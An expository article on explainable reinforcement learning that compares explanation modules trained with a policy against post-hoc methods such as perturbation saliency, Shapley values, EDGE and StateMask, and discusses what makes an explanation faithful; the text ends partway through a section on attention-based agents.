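# Training explanation modules together with reinforcement learning policies, compared with explaining a policy afterwards

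## Policies, explanations and what counts as faithful

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, called the agent, to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment (such as a video game, a simulated robot or a power grid), receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. In modern systems, the rule that turns observations into actions is usually a large neural network, and a person can learn almost nothing from its parameters about why the agent took a particular action. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to explain these actions.

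Researchers explain reinforcement learning agents in two main ways. In post-hoc explanation, they finish training the agent, hold its network fixed, and then produce explanations for it. In joint training, a component that produces explanations learns in the same process as the agent. Joint training is attractive because an explanation built into the agent might reflect what actually drives the agent's actions, while one fitted afterwards may only be a good guess. Whether joint training achieves this is an empirical question, and testing it requires some notation and fairly careful definitions.

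### The reinforcement learning loop

At each time step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a reward $r_t$ and a next state $s_{t+1}$. The policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. Training aims to maximise the expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

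$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With discounting, an agent gets a higher return for reaching the same positive reward in fewer steps. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that reaches a final reward of 1 in 15 steps gets a discounted return of 0.86, and one that needs 17 steps gets 0.84.

Three quantities describe how good a situation is under a given policy:

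$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a], \qquad A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

$V$ is the expected return from a state, $Q$ is the expected return after taking a particular action in that state, and the advantage $A$ is $Q - V$. Training should make an action more likely when its advantage is positive, meaning its expected return is above the policy's average, and less likely when its advantage is negative.

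Most of the agents in this literature learn by an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy. The critic is a second estimator, $V_w$, with its own parameters $w$. After each step the algorithm computes

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_w(s_{t+1}) - V_w(s_t)$$
$$w \leftarrow w + \eta_w\, \delta_t\, \nabla_w V_w(s_t)$$
$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta_\theta\, \gamma^t \delta_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

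where the $\eta$s are step sizes. The number $\delta_t$ is a one-sample estimate of the advantage. The second line improves the critic, and the third moves the policy towards actions that turned out better than the critic predicted.

Many agents observe only part of the state and have to rely on memory for the rest. In *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022) write $x_t$ for the observation and $m_t$ for the agent's internal memory. The memory is updated as $m_{t+1} = f_\theta(x_{t+1}, m_t)$, and the policy is computed from it as $\pi_t = h_\theta(m_t)$. This notation makes it easy to specify what an explanation is computed from and what it feeds into.

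### Explanation modules and readable policies

Some researchers learn a policy that a person can read, such as a decision tree, a set of rules, an equation or a short program. A small decision tree needs no separate explanation, because the tree itself picks the action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which reviews more than 250 papers, lists 54 works that learn an understandable policy directly and 34 that fit a readable surrogate to imitate an opaque policy. Of the 54, 20 concern hierarchical policies, and only 12 of those 20 focus on interpretability.

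An explanation module is a trained component attached to a policy that stays opaque, so policies that people can read directly are a separate subject. The module is meant to explain to a person why the agent acts as it does. Its output might be a saliency map (an image of importance weights laid over the agent's visual input), a decoded belief or a sentence.

The field's usual terms fit explanation modules trained alongside a policy poorly. Saulières calls an explanation intrinsic if it comes from a policy that is interpretable by design, and post-hoc if it comes after learning has finished. A module that learns alongside an opaque network fits neither category. Saulières also finds no consensus on a taxonomy, and Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, find no standard definition or way of evaluating explanations. It is more useful to describe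 these modules by how they are connected to the policy.

### Four ways of connecting a module to a policy

Write $g_\phi$ for the module, with parameters $\phi$, and $z$ for the explanation it outputs.

(a) A module fitted to a fixed policy. Training minimises some explanation loss over $\phi$ alone, with $\theta$ constant:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi L_{\text{exp}}(\phi;\, \theta)$$

The agent behaves exactly as it did before anyone tried to explain it.

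(b) A side decoder that learns in parallel with the policy. Both read the same memory:

$$z_t = g_\phi(m_t), \qquad \pi_t = h_\theta(m_t)$$

The designer then chooses whether to stop the decoder's gradients at $m_t$ or let them pass through. Gradients determine how each parameter changes during training. If they stop at $m_t$, they don't affect the policy's learning, and the decoder has to keep adapting as the memory changes. If they pass through, they also train the memory to hold what the decoder has to report. Roy and colleagues note that designers often let them through because this helps the agent learn useful internal representations. In both cases, no other part of the agent uses $z_t$.

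(c) A bottleneck. The action has to pass through the explanation:

$$z_t = g_\phi(m_t), \qquad \pi_t = h_\theta(z_t)$$

(d) A module whose importance weights enter the policy's updates. In the simplest form a weight $c_t$, produced by $g_\phi$, multiplies the actor's learning step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta_\theta\, \gamma^t\, c_t\, \delta_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

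The weight can also enter through the reward or the critic. Many algorithms already have a multiplier in about the same place, the importance-sampling ratio $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)$. This ratio only corrects for data that an older policy gathered, so it isn't an explanation, despite the word "importance" in its name.

"Joint training" covers the side decoder, the bottleneck and the weighted update, which provide different assurances, though people sometimes discuss them as if they were equivalent in this respect. An accurate side decoder shows that the agent's memory contains some information. A bottleneck makes the action depend on $z$ by construction, which is why Roy and colleagues call such structured intermediates faithful by design. But they also note that the designer has to rebuild the base system around the explanation, needs enough domain knowledge or data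 to do it, and often finds that the representations best for performance are poor ones for explaining.

With weighted updates, we know only that the weights affected learning. The finished policy can run without the module, and which inputs it uses by then is an open question. Better returns don't answer it, because a weight that happened to act like a better step size could raise the return while being worthless as an account of what matters. Multiplying by $c_t$ can change the expected gradient, whereas subtracting $V$ in the advantage leaves it unchanged and only reduces the variance, a point on which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns readers against confusion.

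### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations that most later work relies on. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's output, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. An explanation can easily have one property without the other. For example, a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote will produce similar ones, regardless of how the model being explained reached its output.

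Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of explanations in user studies measures only plausibility, because a person who could see whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They also argue that helping users is not evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users come to trust the highlighted words more than the highlighted punctuation and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg think a designer's claim that a model is inherently interpretable also has to be verified. They want faithfulness judged by degree rather than as a yes or no, because any explanation simplifies the computation and will be wrong somewhere.

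Simulatability is the degree to which an explanation lets a person predict what the model will do. In a forward-simulation test, people see the input and the explanation but not the model, and guess the output. Some researchers define explainability itself this way. Qing and colleagues, for example, cite a definition of it as the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result. Simulatability is easier to measure than faithfulness but doesn't guarantee it, because a person can predict correctly from a false explanation of how the model works.

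For agents that output reports about themselves, Roy and colleagues split faithfulness into a weak and a strong form. Suppose the module outputs $z$. Correlational faithfulness is the degree to which the agent's behaviour is consistent with $z$ when nobody interferes. For causal faithfulness, an experimenter overwrites $z$ with some other value $z'$ and measures how far the behaviour becomes consistent with $z'$ instead. A side decoder can do well on the correlational measure, but it cannot have any causal faithfulness at all, because $z$ has no route to the action. (Roy and colleagues went on to train agents to act on their own reports, precisely to create such a route.)

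Any explanation fitted to a fixed policy fails the causal test, because it describes the network and is not part of it, but it may still be accurate. A saliency map, for example, may be entirely right about which pixels matter, even though editing the map does not change what the policy does. Checking the map requires intervening on the pixels. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, a paper on language models, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) draw the same distinction under other names. "Explanatory" faithfulness concerns whether the explanation reflects the decision process, and experimenters usually test it by changing the input. "Causal" faithfulness also requires the output to depend on the explanation, so the explanation must at least come first.

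Siegel and colleagues also found a flaw in one common input test. The test inserts a word into a question and, if this changes the answer, checks whether the explanation mentions the word. An explanation that repeats the whole input can never fail. Something similar happened with Llama 2 70B, a language model, on a set of commonsense questions. When it explained its answers after giving them, the explanations left out an influential word in only 24.1% of cases, compared with 29.3% on a set of sentence pairs. But the correlation between how much a word mattered and whether the explanation mentioned it was only 0.083 on the commonsense questions, compared with 0.411 on the sentence pairs. An importance map that highlights the entire screen would likewise include every influential part without showing which parts mattered.

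### Deletion and insertion tests

The standard input test for importance weights comes from image classification. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) ranks an image's pixels by the weights an explanation assigns them, then removes them from most to least important while recording the probability of the predicted class. If the weights are right, the probability falls sharply early on and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so good weights give a large area. For an agent, the natural quantity to track is the probability of the action the policy chose.

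Removing a pixel means replacing it with another value, which can itself affect the model's output. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that if the pixels restored to a blank canvas happen to form an oval, a classifier may identify a balloon. To reduce this effect, they start the insertion test from a blurred image. For deletion they use a constant value instead, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. *EvalAttAI* (2023) argues that models have not learned to interpret missing pixels, so some of the drop may occur because the image is unfamiliar. It uses a random ordering as the baseline. A policy trained with a mask over its inputs has already processed dimmed pixels, so the same deletion may disturb it less than it disturbs an ordinary policy, and the two policies' deletion curves are not directly comparable.

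An explanation can score no better than a random baseline on a test of faithfulness. In an experiment with an ImageNet classifier in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022), a random mask scored 0.13 on deletion, where lower is better. Two gradient-based methods scored 0.08 and 0.10, and two versions of a learned mask scored 0.13 and 0.21. The learned mask that did worst on deletion did best on insertion onto a blurred image, scoring 0.85 against 0.31 for the random mask. The two tests can therefore rank the same explanations in opposite orders. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats such disagreement as general, because each test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions and the conclusions vary with the proxy.

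### Two sensors that always agree

Suppose a robot has two sensors, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that each read 1 when there is a wall ahead. In training, they always had the same reading. The learned policy turns the robot when $x_1 = 1$ and does not use $x_2$.

A side decoder attached to the robot to report why it turned could output "sensor 1 detected a wall" or "sensor 2 detected a wall". Both reports are accurate on every step. The decoder can learn to produce either one perfectly, even if the robot's memory stores nothing from $x_2$, because a copy of $x_1$ works just as well. Both reports are consistent with the robot's behaviour, so both have full correlational faithfulness. Both are also fully simulatable, because a person told only about sensor 2 will predict every turn.

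Telling the reports apart requires setting $x_1$ and $x_2$ to different values. The robot still turns when $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 0, but drives straight on when $x_1$ is 0 and $x_2$ is 1.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) contains nearly the same case in symbols. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, the first input is a fair coin, and the second matches it with probability $p$. Then

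$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid do(x_2 = 1)] = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_2 = 1] = p$$

where $do$ means that someone sets the value by hand instead of observing it. Setting the second input changes nothing. Observing it moves the expected output to $p$, which is 1 when the sensors always agree.

This also happens with real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from health records of 25,535 people, leaving body mass index out of its inputs. A method that divides credit based on what one would observe still gave body mass index a share, because it correlates with inputs the model does use. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as simply an error, because spreading credit over correlated inputs recovered more of the true causes when the goal was to find which genes drove a simulated drug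 response. To explain the model itself, they recommend intervening on its inputs.

They also record a fair objection to intervention, that it evaluates the model on inputs that could never occur. The robot's sensors have never disagreed, so what it does when they disagree is arguably an accident of training. But the sensors will disagree when one of them breaks, and an engineer who believed the report about sensor 2 would be protecting the wrong sensor.

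Trained networks can likewise contain information that they don't use. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the practice of training small classifiers to read properties out of a network's activations, and observes that early work largely assumed the network used what the classifier found. Later studies tested this by intervening on the activations, with mixed results. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a mismatch in both directions in vision models that count objects. The count was easy to decode from the final layer's object tokens, but swapping those tokens no longer affected the prediction. Swapping middle-layer tokens flipped the prediction, even though little of the count was decodable there. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes an experiment on true and deceptive statements. Removing features that the classifier shared with the model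 flipped the model's output substantially more often than removing the same number of features that only the classifier relied on.

A bottleneck doesn't solve the two-sensor problem. Suppose the robot's action passes through a single number $z$, which is labelled "reading of sensor 2" and trained to match $x_2$. The network can match $x_2$ perfectly by computing $z$ from $x_1$. The explanation is then causally faithful in Roy and colleagues' sense, because the robot follows the new value when an experimenter overwrites $z$. But the label is false, since unplugging sensor 2 doesn't change what the robot does.

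## Explaining a fixed policy after training

Once training has finished, researchers can run the policy on as many altered inputs as they like. Most post-hoc methods alter a patch of the screen, a set of input features or the actions at some time steps, and then measure the effect on the agent's actions or its return. Because the policy stays fixed, explaining it does not reduce its performance.

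### Perturbation saliency

Greydanus and colleagues introduced perturbation saliency for agents that play Atari video games in 2017. The procedure runs the policy on a frame $s$ and records its logits $\ell_\theta(s)$, the scores that the network converts into action probabilities. It then blurs a small region around location $i$ to get an altered frame $s'_i$, runs the policy again, and measures how far the logits have moved:

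$$\Delta_i = \lVert \ell_\theta(s) - \ell_\theta(s'_i) \rVert$$

Repeating this across the frame gives a saliency map with a number for every location. Applying the same procedure to the critic shows which regions affect the estimated value. Two similar methods are object saliency, which covers a whole object with the background colour and measures the change in $Q$, and Jacobian saliency, which uses the gradient of the logits with respect to the pixels.

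Blurring a region is an intervention, so perturbation maps avoid the mistake that the side decoder could make with the two sensors. If the policy ignores a region, blurring it doesn't change the logits. But people usually go on to make claims from the maps, such as "the agent has learned to aim at the tunnel". In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested whether the maps support such claims.

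Atrey et al. (2020) first examined how researchers were using saliency maps. In a survey of 90 papers, they found 46 claims about agents, drawn from 11 of the papers. All 46 treated the bright regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour, but only 3 were accompanied by a further experiment. Some were hard to test even in principle, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. One of the three experiments was very simple. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man had memorised positions, so they added a pellet beside its usual route, and the agent did not eat it.

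Atrey and colleagues then trained agents on versions of two games, Breakout and Amidar, in which an experimenter can set the game's state directly. The game draws the frame from the altered state, so the policy receives a proper game image, unlike when a frame is blurred.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, and can score quickly by opening a tunnel to the top rows. The tunnel was bright on the agent's saliency map. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the bright region should have followed the tunnel when the bricks were moved sideways. Instead, the saliency on the tunnel weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern.

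In Amidar, a maze game like Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. This suggested that the agent used the score to keep track of its route. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps, or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's reward changed by different amounts, usually because it died early, while the saliency on the score followed almost the same course as in the unaltered game. For object saliency, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. (The text calls all but one of these correlations statistically insignificant, though the appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. They are small either way.)

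The third hypothesis was that enemies become more salient as they get closer to the player. With perturbation saliency, distance and saliency were weakly correlated in the recorded frames, at −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies by hand, only one of the five showed a statistically detectable effect, with a correlation of −0.13.

The Amidar result is slightly more favorable to saliency maps than it first appears. Changing the score changed how well the agent played, so the policy did depend on the score, and the map correctly showed which pixels mattered. But it didn't show how the policy used them, and it looked nearly the same whether the agent played well or badly. Atrey and colleagues conclude that the maps are useful for finding hypotheses, which then need to be tested by experiment. They tested only two games and one training algorithm, so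 the result doesn't show how often such hypotheses fail in general.

VisionMask, the method in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), trains a network to output a separate saliency map for every action available to the agent. A person can compare the pixels highlighted for "left" with those highlighted for "right", but must still infer what those pixels mean in the game, as with less detailed maps.

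### Shapley values

Altering one region at a time also misses features that can substitute for each other. If either of two features is enough to trigger an action, hiding only one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, address this by considering every combination of features.

Let $F$ be the set of features and $v(C)$ the quantity to be explained when only the features in $C$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

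$$\Phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

If the features are revealed one at a time in a random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $C$ come before $i$, and the bracket is how much $i$ adds when it is revealed. So $\Phi_i$ is the average contribution of feature $i$, and the values of all the features add up to $v(F) - v(\emptyset)$.

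For an agent, there is more than one quantity worth explaining. The framework called SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning) separates three, which Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, define as follows. For behaviour, $v(C)$ is the expected probability of an action:

$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_\theta(a \mid S) \,\big|\, S^C = s^C\big]$$

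Here $S$ is a random state from those the agent visits, restricted to states that match the current one on the features in $C$. For prediction, the critic's estimate $V_w(S)$ replaces the action probability. For outcome, $v(C)$ is the return the agent would get if it chose its action in this one state using only the features in $C$ and followed its usual policy everywhere else.

These can give very different answers. Suppose an agent is in a corridor and always moves forward. The distance to the exit gets no credit for its behaviour, because the agent would move forward at any distance, but it may get most of the credit for the predicted return. Now suppose the colour of a sign determines which of two equally good routes the agent takes. The colour gets credit for behaviour and none for the outcome. (None of the three identifies the future events that the agent was acting to bring about,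 which some researchers record while the value function is still learning.)

The condition $S^C = s^C$ has a consequence for faithfulness that is easy to work out with the robot whose two sensors always agree. Suppose there is a wall ahead half the time, and both sensors currently read 1. Knowing neither sensor, the probability of turning is $\tfrac{1}{2}$. Knowing either one, it is 1, because each reading reveals the other. The formula then gives

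$$\Phi_1 = \Phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

So the two sensors share the credit equally, even though the policy never uses the second one. If an experimenter set the readings by hand, as Chen and colleagues recommend for explaining a model, knowing only sensor 2 would leave the probability at $\tfrac{1}{2}$, and the values would be $\tfrac{1}{2}$ for sensor 1 and 0 for sensor 2. Even an exact SVERL explanation of behaviour can therefore credit an input that the policy ignores.

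The approximation is still needed in practice, because $n$ features have $2^n$ subsets and each $v(C)$ is an average over many states. FastSVERL, Beechey and Şimşek's method, trains two networks to do the work. The first receives a state with the features outside $C$ replaced by an impossible value, and learns to predict the policy's action probability by minimising squared error. It can't recover the exact probability from partial information, so the best it can do is predict the average, which is $v(C)$. The second network outputs all the Shapley values for a state at once, by minimising

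$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big|\,v(C) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in C} \hat\Phi_i(s,a)\Big|^2$$

over states, actions and random subsets. A final correction spreads any shortfall equally over the features so that they add up to the right total. Explaining outcomes takes an extra network, which estimates the return for any combination of state and visible features.

Beechey and Şimşek measured the error on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, where they could compute the exact values. Over 20 runs, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour function, the outcome function and the outcome Shapley values. For a probability, that threshold still allows a typical error of nearly 0.1. Errors in the earlier networks also carried over into the later ones.

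On larger versions of the game, with 24 to 36 features and at least $2.8 \times 10^{11}$ states in the largest, the second network's final training loss was between 0.001 and 0.002. This low loss only means that the second network agrees closely with the first, which may itself be wrong; it does not measure error against the true values. For one position in the largest game, the explanation credited the three guesses that were enough to work out which letters the code contained, and gave no credit to the empty rows. This is plausible, but Beechey and Şimşek warn against reading too much into it.

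FastSVERL can also learn while the policy is still changing, using the agent's replay buffer, the store of past experience that the agent itself learns from. Much of that experience comes from older policies, so Beechey and Şimşek weight each example by the importance-sampling ratio. In the small Mastermind game, this weighting reduced the error, though fresh data from the final policy gave better results. When they trained the explanation networks alongside the agent, with one or two updates per policy update, the error rose sharply while the agent was improving fast. With 10 or 50 updates, it stayed fairly low throughout.

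The explanation networks have their own parameters and their own losses, so none of this alters the policy. In effect, the arrangement is a side decoder with its gradients stopped. It runs during training but provides the same assurance as a post-hoc explanation. (Feeding Shapley-based weights back into an actor-critic's updates is a different matter, because that does change the policy.)

### Which time steps matter

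A person investigating a lost game may care less about pixels than about the moment when the agent lost it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, look for the time steps that matter most to an agent's final reward. They collect finished episodes and fit a separate model that predicts the final reward from the states and actions. A recurrent network encodes each step, and a Gaussian process (a statistical model that assigns similar outputs to similar inputs) combines similarities between steps with similarities between whole episodes. The last layer is a linear regression

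$$y = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_T f_T + \text{noise}$$

where $f_t$ is the processed value for step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ serves as the importance of that step. In the basic version the weights are the same for every episode.

EDGE needs only recorded play, not access to the policy network. This makes it widely applicable, but its weights describe a reward predictor rather than the policy. A step could predict winning without contributing to it, for example because the agent is already far ahead by then.

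Guo and colleagues therefore check the weights by intervention. They find the longest unbroken run among the top-ranked steps, replay the episode up to its start, force random actions until its end, and let the policy finish the game. If the run has length $l$ in an episode of length $T$, and the reward changes by $d$, the score is

$$\log\frac{l}{T} - \log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}}$$

A low score means that a short interruption changed the reward a lot. EDGE had the best scores on all three games tested. In Pong, forcing random actions at the steps that EDGE ranked highest lowered the agent's win rate by 65 percentage points, compared with 20 to 30 points for four alternative methods.

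Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, build this kind of intervention into the training of the explanation. Their mask network looks at each state and outputs $b_t = 0$ or $b_t = 1$. If it outputs 0, the agent takes its usual action, and if it outputs 1, a random action replaces it. Write $\eta$ for the expected discounted return. The mask network's parameters $\phi$ minimise

$$\big|\,\eta(\text{masked agent}) - \eta(\pi_\theta)\,\big| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[b_t] \ge c$$

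The constraint rules out the trivial solution of never masking an action. Once the network has learned at which steps random actions do no harm, a step's importance is the probability that the network keeps the agent's action. In Pong, the unimportant steps are mostly those in which the ball is moving away from the agent.

The objective uses the absolute difference, so the mask network is not rewarded for making a weak agent play better. When Cheng and colleagues maximised the masked agent's return instead, the explanations of poorly trained agents became less faithful. In StateMask, the policy is fixed and forms part of the mask network's environment. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025), by some of the same researchers, describes the mask network as training in parallel with the policy, which could suggest joint training.

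Across ten games, the masked agent's return differed from the original agent's by 5.17% on average and 14.98% at worst. StateMask also scored highest in every game on a version of Guo and colleagues' fidelity test in which higher is better. Cheng and colleagues then forced random actions at the 10% of steps that each method ranked highest. The table gives the resulting change in win rate, in percentage points. Value-max ranks states by their estimated value, and LazyMDP ranks them by how much better the best action is than the average one.

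| Game | EDGE | Value-max | LazyMDP | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −63.0 | −0.4 | −36.2 | −84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −2.6 | −14.8 | −28.9 | −35.9 |
| Connect 4 | −33.3 | −26.3 | −22.6 | −35.4 |
| DouDizhu | −0.3 | −18.6 | −25.2 | −29.9 |
| StarCraft II | −70.0 | −77.3 | −72.0 | −83.0 |

StateMask comes first in every row, though in Connect 4 and StarCraft II its lead over the runner-up is smaller than its own standard deviation. EDGE's result in You-Shall-Not-Pass, a game in which one simulated figure tries to run past another, is odd. Guo and colleagues had reported a drop of 35 points there with a somewhat different attack, so such figures evidently depend a lot on the set-up.

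The fidelity test also favours StateMask by design. It randomises the actions at the important steps and measures the damage, while StateMask trains its mask network to find steps where randomising does no damage. Training for the property you want is reasonable, but the result shows only that the return depends on the agent acting sensibly at the important steps. It doesn't show which part of the observation led to the agent's actions. Cheng and colleagues also note that the mask may miss important steps whose good and bad effects cancel out within an episode.

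*StateMask* also includes a user study, in which 41 people watched videos of a game and chose the explanation that best matched their intuition. 71% chose StateMask's explanation when the agent was nearly optimal, and 59% did when it was not. These numbers measure plausibility and don't add to the evidence from the interventions. *RICE* (2024) later simplified the training of the mask and used the mask to pick starting points for further training, so it improves the policy as well as explaining it.

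### Matching actions or matching rewards

StateMask measures importance by the return, while perturbation saliency measures it by the policy's output. In *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that explanations of what an agent sees should also use rewards. They object to a common kind of post-hoc method, which they call action matching, that learns a mask over the input image so that the policy takes the same action as on the original. They say this explains a neural network rather than an agent whose goal is reward.

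Requiring an explanation to reproduce a policy's actions may cause two problems. A car that steers left by 0.12 and one that steers left by 0.15 both avoid the oncoming traffic, so a mask that has to reproduce the exact number may highlight details that don't matter. An agent that moves right to catch a ball may also take the same action as one that moves right to avoid a ball, and action matching would then explain both in the same way.

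Their alternative keeps the policy fixed and trains a mask so that the masked input earns the same reward. If $a_t$ is the action the policy takes on the original image and $\tilde a_t$ the action it takes on the masked one, the mask network maximises

$$-D\big(R(s_t, a_t),\, R(s_t, \tilde a_t)\big) - \alpha \lVert \text{mask}_t \rVert_1$$

where $D$ measures the difference between the two rewards and the second term keeps the mask small. Gradients can't pass through the environment's reward function, so the mask network has to learn by reinforcement learning too. A longer version compares the rewards over several steps.

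On Atari games, it made little difference whether the masks were trained with reward matching or action matching. When the policy received only the masked input, it scored 2,802 on Enduro with reward matching and 2,755 with action matching. On Space Invaders, the scores were 738 and 740. The policy scored much lower on Enduro with masks from a perturbation method (1,741) and a gradient method (820).

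The two approaches gave different explanations in Duckietown, a driving simulator. Action matching highlighted the white lines on both sides of the road and the yellow line in the middle, while reward matching mostly highlighted the right white line. Yang and colleagues then deleted the lines one at a time. The policy drove about as well as before without the yellow line, slightly worse without the left line, and much worse without the right line. They also trained a new policy on roads with no yellow line, and action matching still highlighted the line when it was present.

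They conclude that the attention to the yellow line is redundant. This follows if redundant means that the agent doesn't need the line to earn its reward, but the line could still change the steering without changing the return. One of their measurements suggests that it does, since the actions on masked and original images agreed less closely when the yellow line was missing and more closely when they added two extra yellow lines. Even the policy that never saw a yellow line in training might react to one. Testing this would require deleting the line and recording the steering.

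The example of the two balls raises the same issue. If both agents compute "move right" from the image in the same way, an account of what drives the action should be the same for both. The difference in their purposes lies in the rewards used to train them. Yang and colleagues concede that action matching helps people predict what the agent will do, and they hope the two approaches can complement each other. Beechey and Şimşek already allow for both by explaining behaviour and outcome separately. If being faithful means capturing what determines the agent's behaviour, an explanation should target the action, and a mask that only preserves the reward can leave out real causes of the action.

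### Can an explanation be faithful without being the model?

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made an argument that would apply to every method above. If a post-hoc explanation agreed with the model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong in some cases, and the user may not know which ones. Rudin concludes that people should use models they can read directly, at least when the stakes are high.

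Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, accepts that post-hoc explanations are approximate but denies that this makes them worthless. Scientists routinely learn from simplified models that they know are partly false, and an interpretable model also simplifies the world. People need to know where the simplification fails and test what it suggests. Oh's main example is a study of pancreatic tissue by Klein and colleagues. Post-hoc explanations of a model that detects type 2 diabetes suggested that clusters of hormone-producing cells lie closer to fat cells in patients with the disease, and the researchers then confirmed this by measuring the tissue.

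This is a good defence of post-hoc methods in biology, but it treats the explanation as being about the disease rather than the model. Klein and colleagues wanted to understand diabetes, so they could check the explanation against the tissue even if it misdescribed the model. In reinforcement learning, people usually want to understand the policy itself, so there is nothing else to check the explanation against. Oh's paper excludes reinforcement learning from its scope.

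A better reply to Rudin for the methods in this section is that the argument assumes an explanation is a replacement for the model, a second function that should give the same outputs. That describes a decision tree that imitates a policy, but not a perturbation map, which records how far the logits moved when someone blurred each region. This record can be completely accurate even if the policy can't be reconstructed from it. Exact Shapley values also accurately describe a policy and the states it visits. Rudin's argument applies more strongly to EDGE, because its weights come from a substitute model of the reward.

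This reply defends only the measurements, and people usually want to infer more from them. Atrey and colleagues changed the game and found that plausible inferences from saliency maps failed. Oh cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that widely used attribution methods, including one based on Shapley values, can do no better than random guessing when used to infer how a model behaves. Oh's advice to treat explanations as hypotheses and test them does apply to agents, and Atrey and colleagues recommend something similar.

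Rudin's argument also applies to a side decoder that learns alongside the policy from the first step. The decoder is still a separate explanation of an opaque network, and it can be wrong in the same ways as one fitted afterwards.

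## Attention and masks built into the policy network

Unlike a side decoder, attention produces an explanation that the policy uses to choose its action. The network computes a weight for every part of the screen, adds the parts together in proportion to their weights, and uses the total to choose an action. The weights look much like a saliency map when drawn over the screen, but the agent needs them to act and learns them along with the rest of the policy.

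### An agent that queries the screen

*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) describes an Atari-playing agent with attention built into its policy network. At each step, a convolutional network processes the frame, and a recurrent layer combines the output with information stored from earlier frames to produce a grid of 27 × 20 locations with 128 numbers at each. Eight of these numbers form the location's key, which the agent uses for matching, and the other 120 form its value, which holds the information to pass on. Both also receive a fixed 64-number code for the location's position.

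The agent's memory, a second recurrent network, produces four queries from its state at the previous step. Write $q^n$ for a query, and $K_{ij}$ and $V_{ij}$ for the key and value at location $(i,j)$. The attention map $A^n$ and the answer $u^n$ are

$$A^n_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q^n \cdot K_{ij})}{\sum_{i',j'} \exp(q^n \cdot K_{i'j'})}, \qquad u^n = \sum_{i,j} A^n_{ij} V_{ij}$$

The first formula is a softmax, which turns the matching scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The memory then receives the four answers, the queries, the previous action and the previous reward, and outputs the action probabilities and the estimated value. The current frame can affect the action only through the answers, which contain 736 numbers, compared with 69,120 in the grid.

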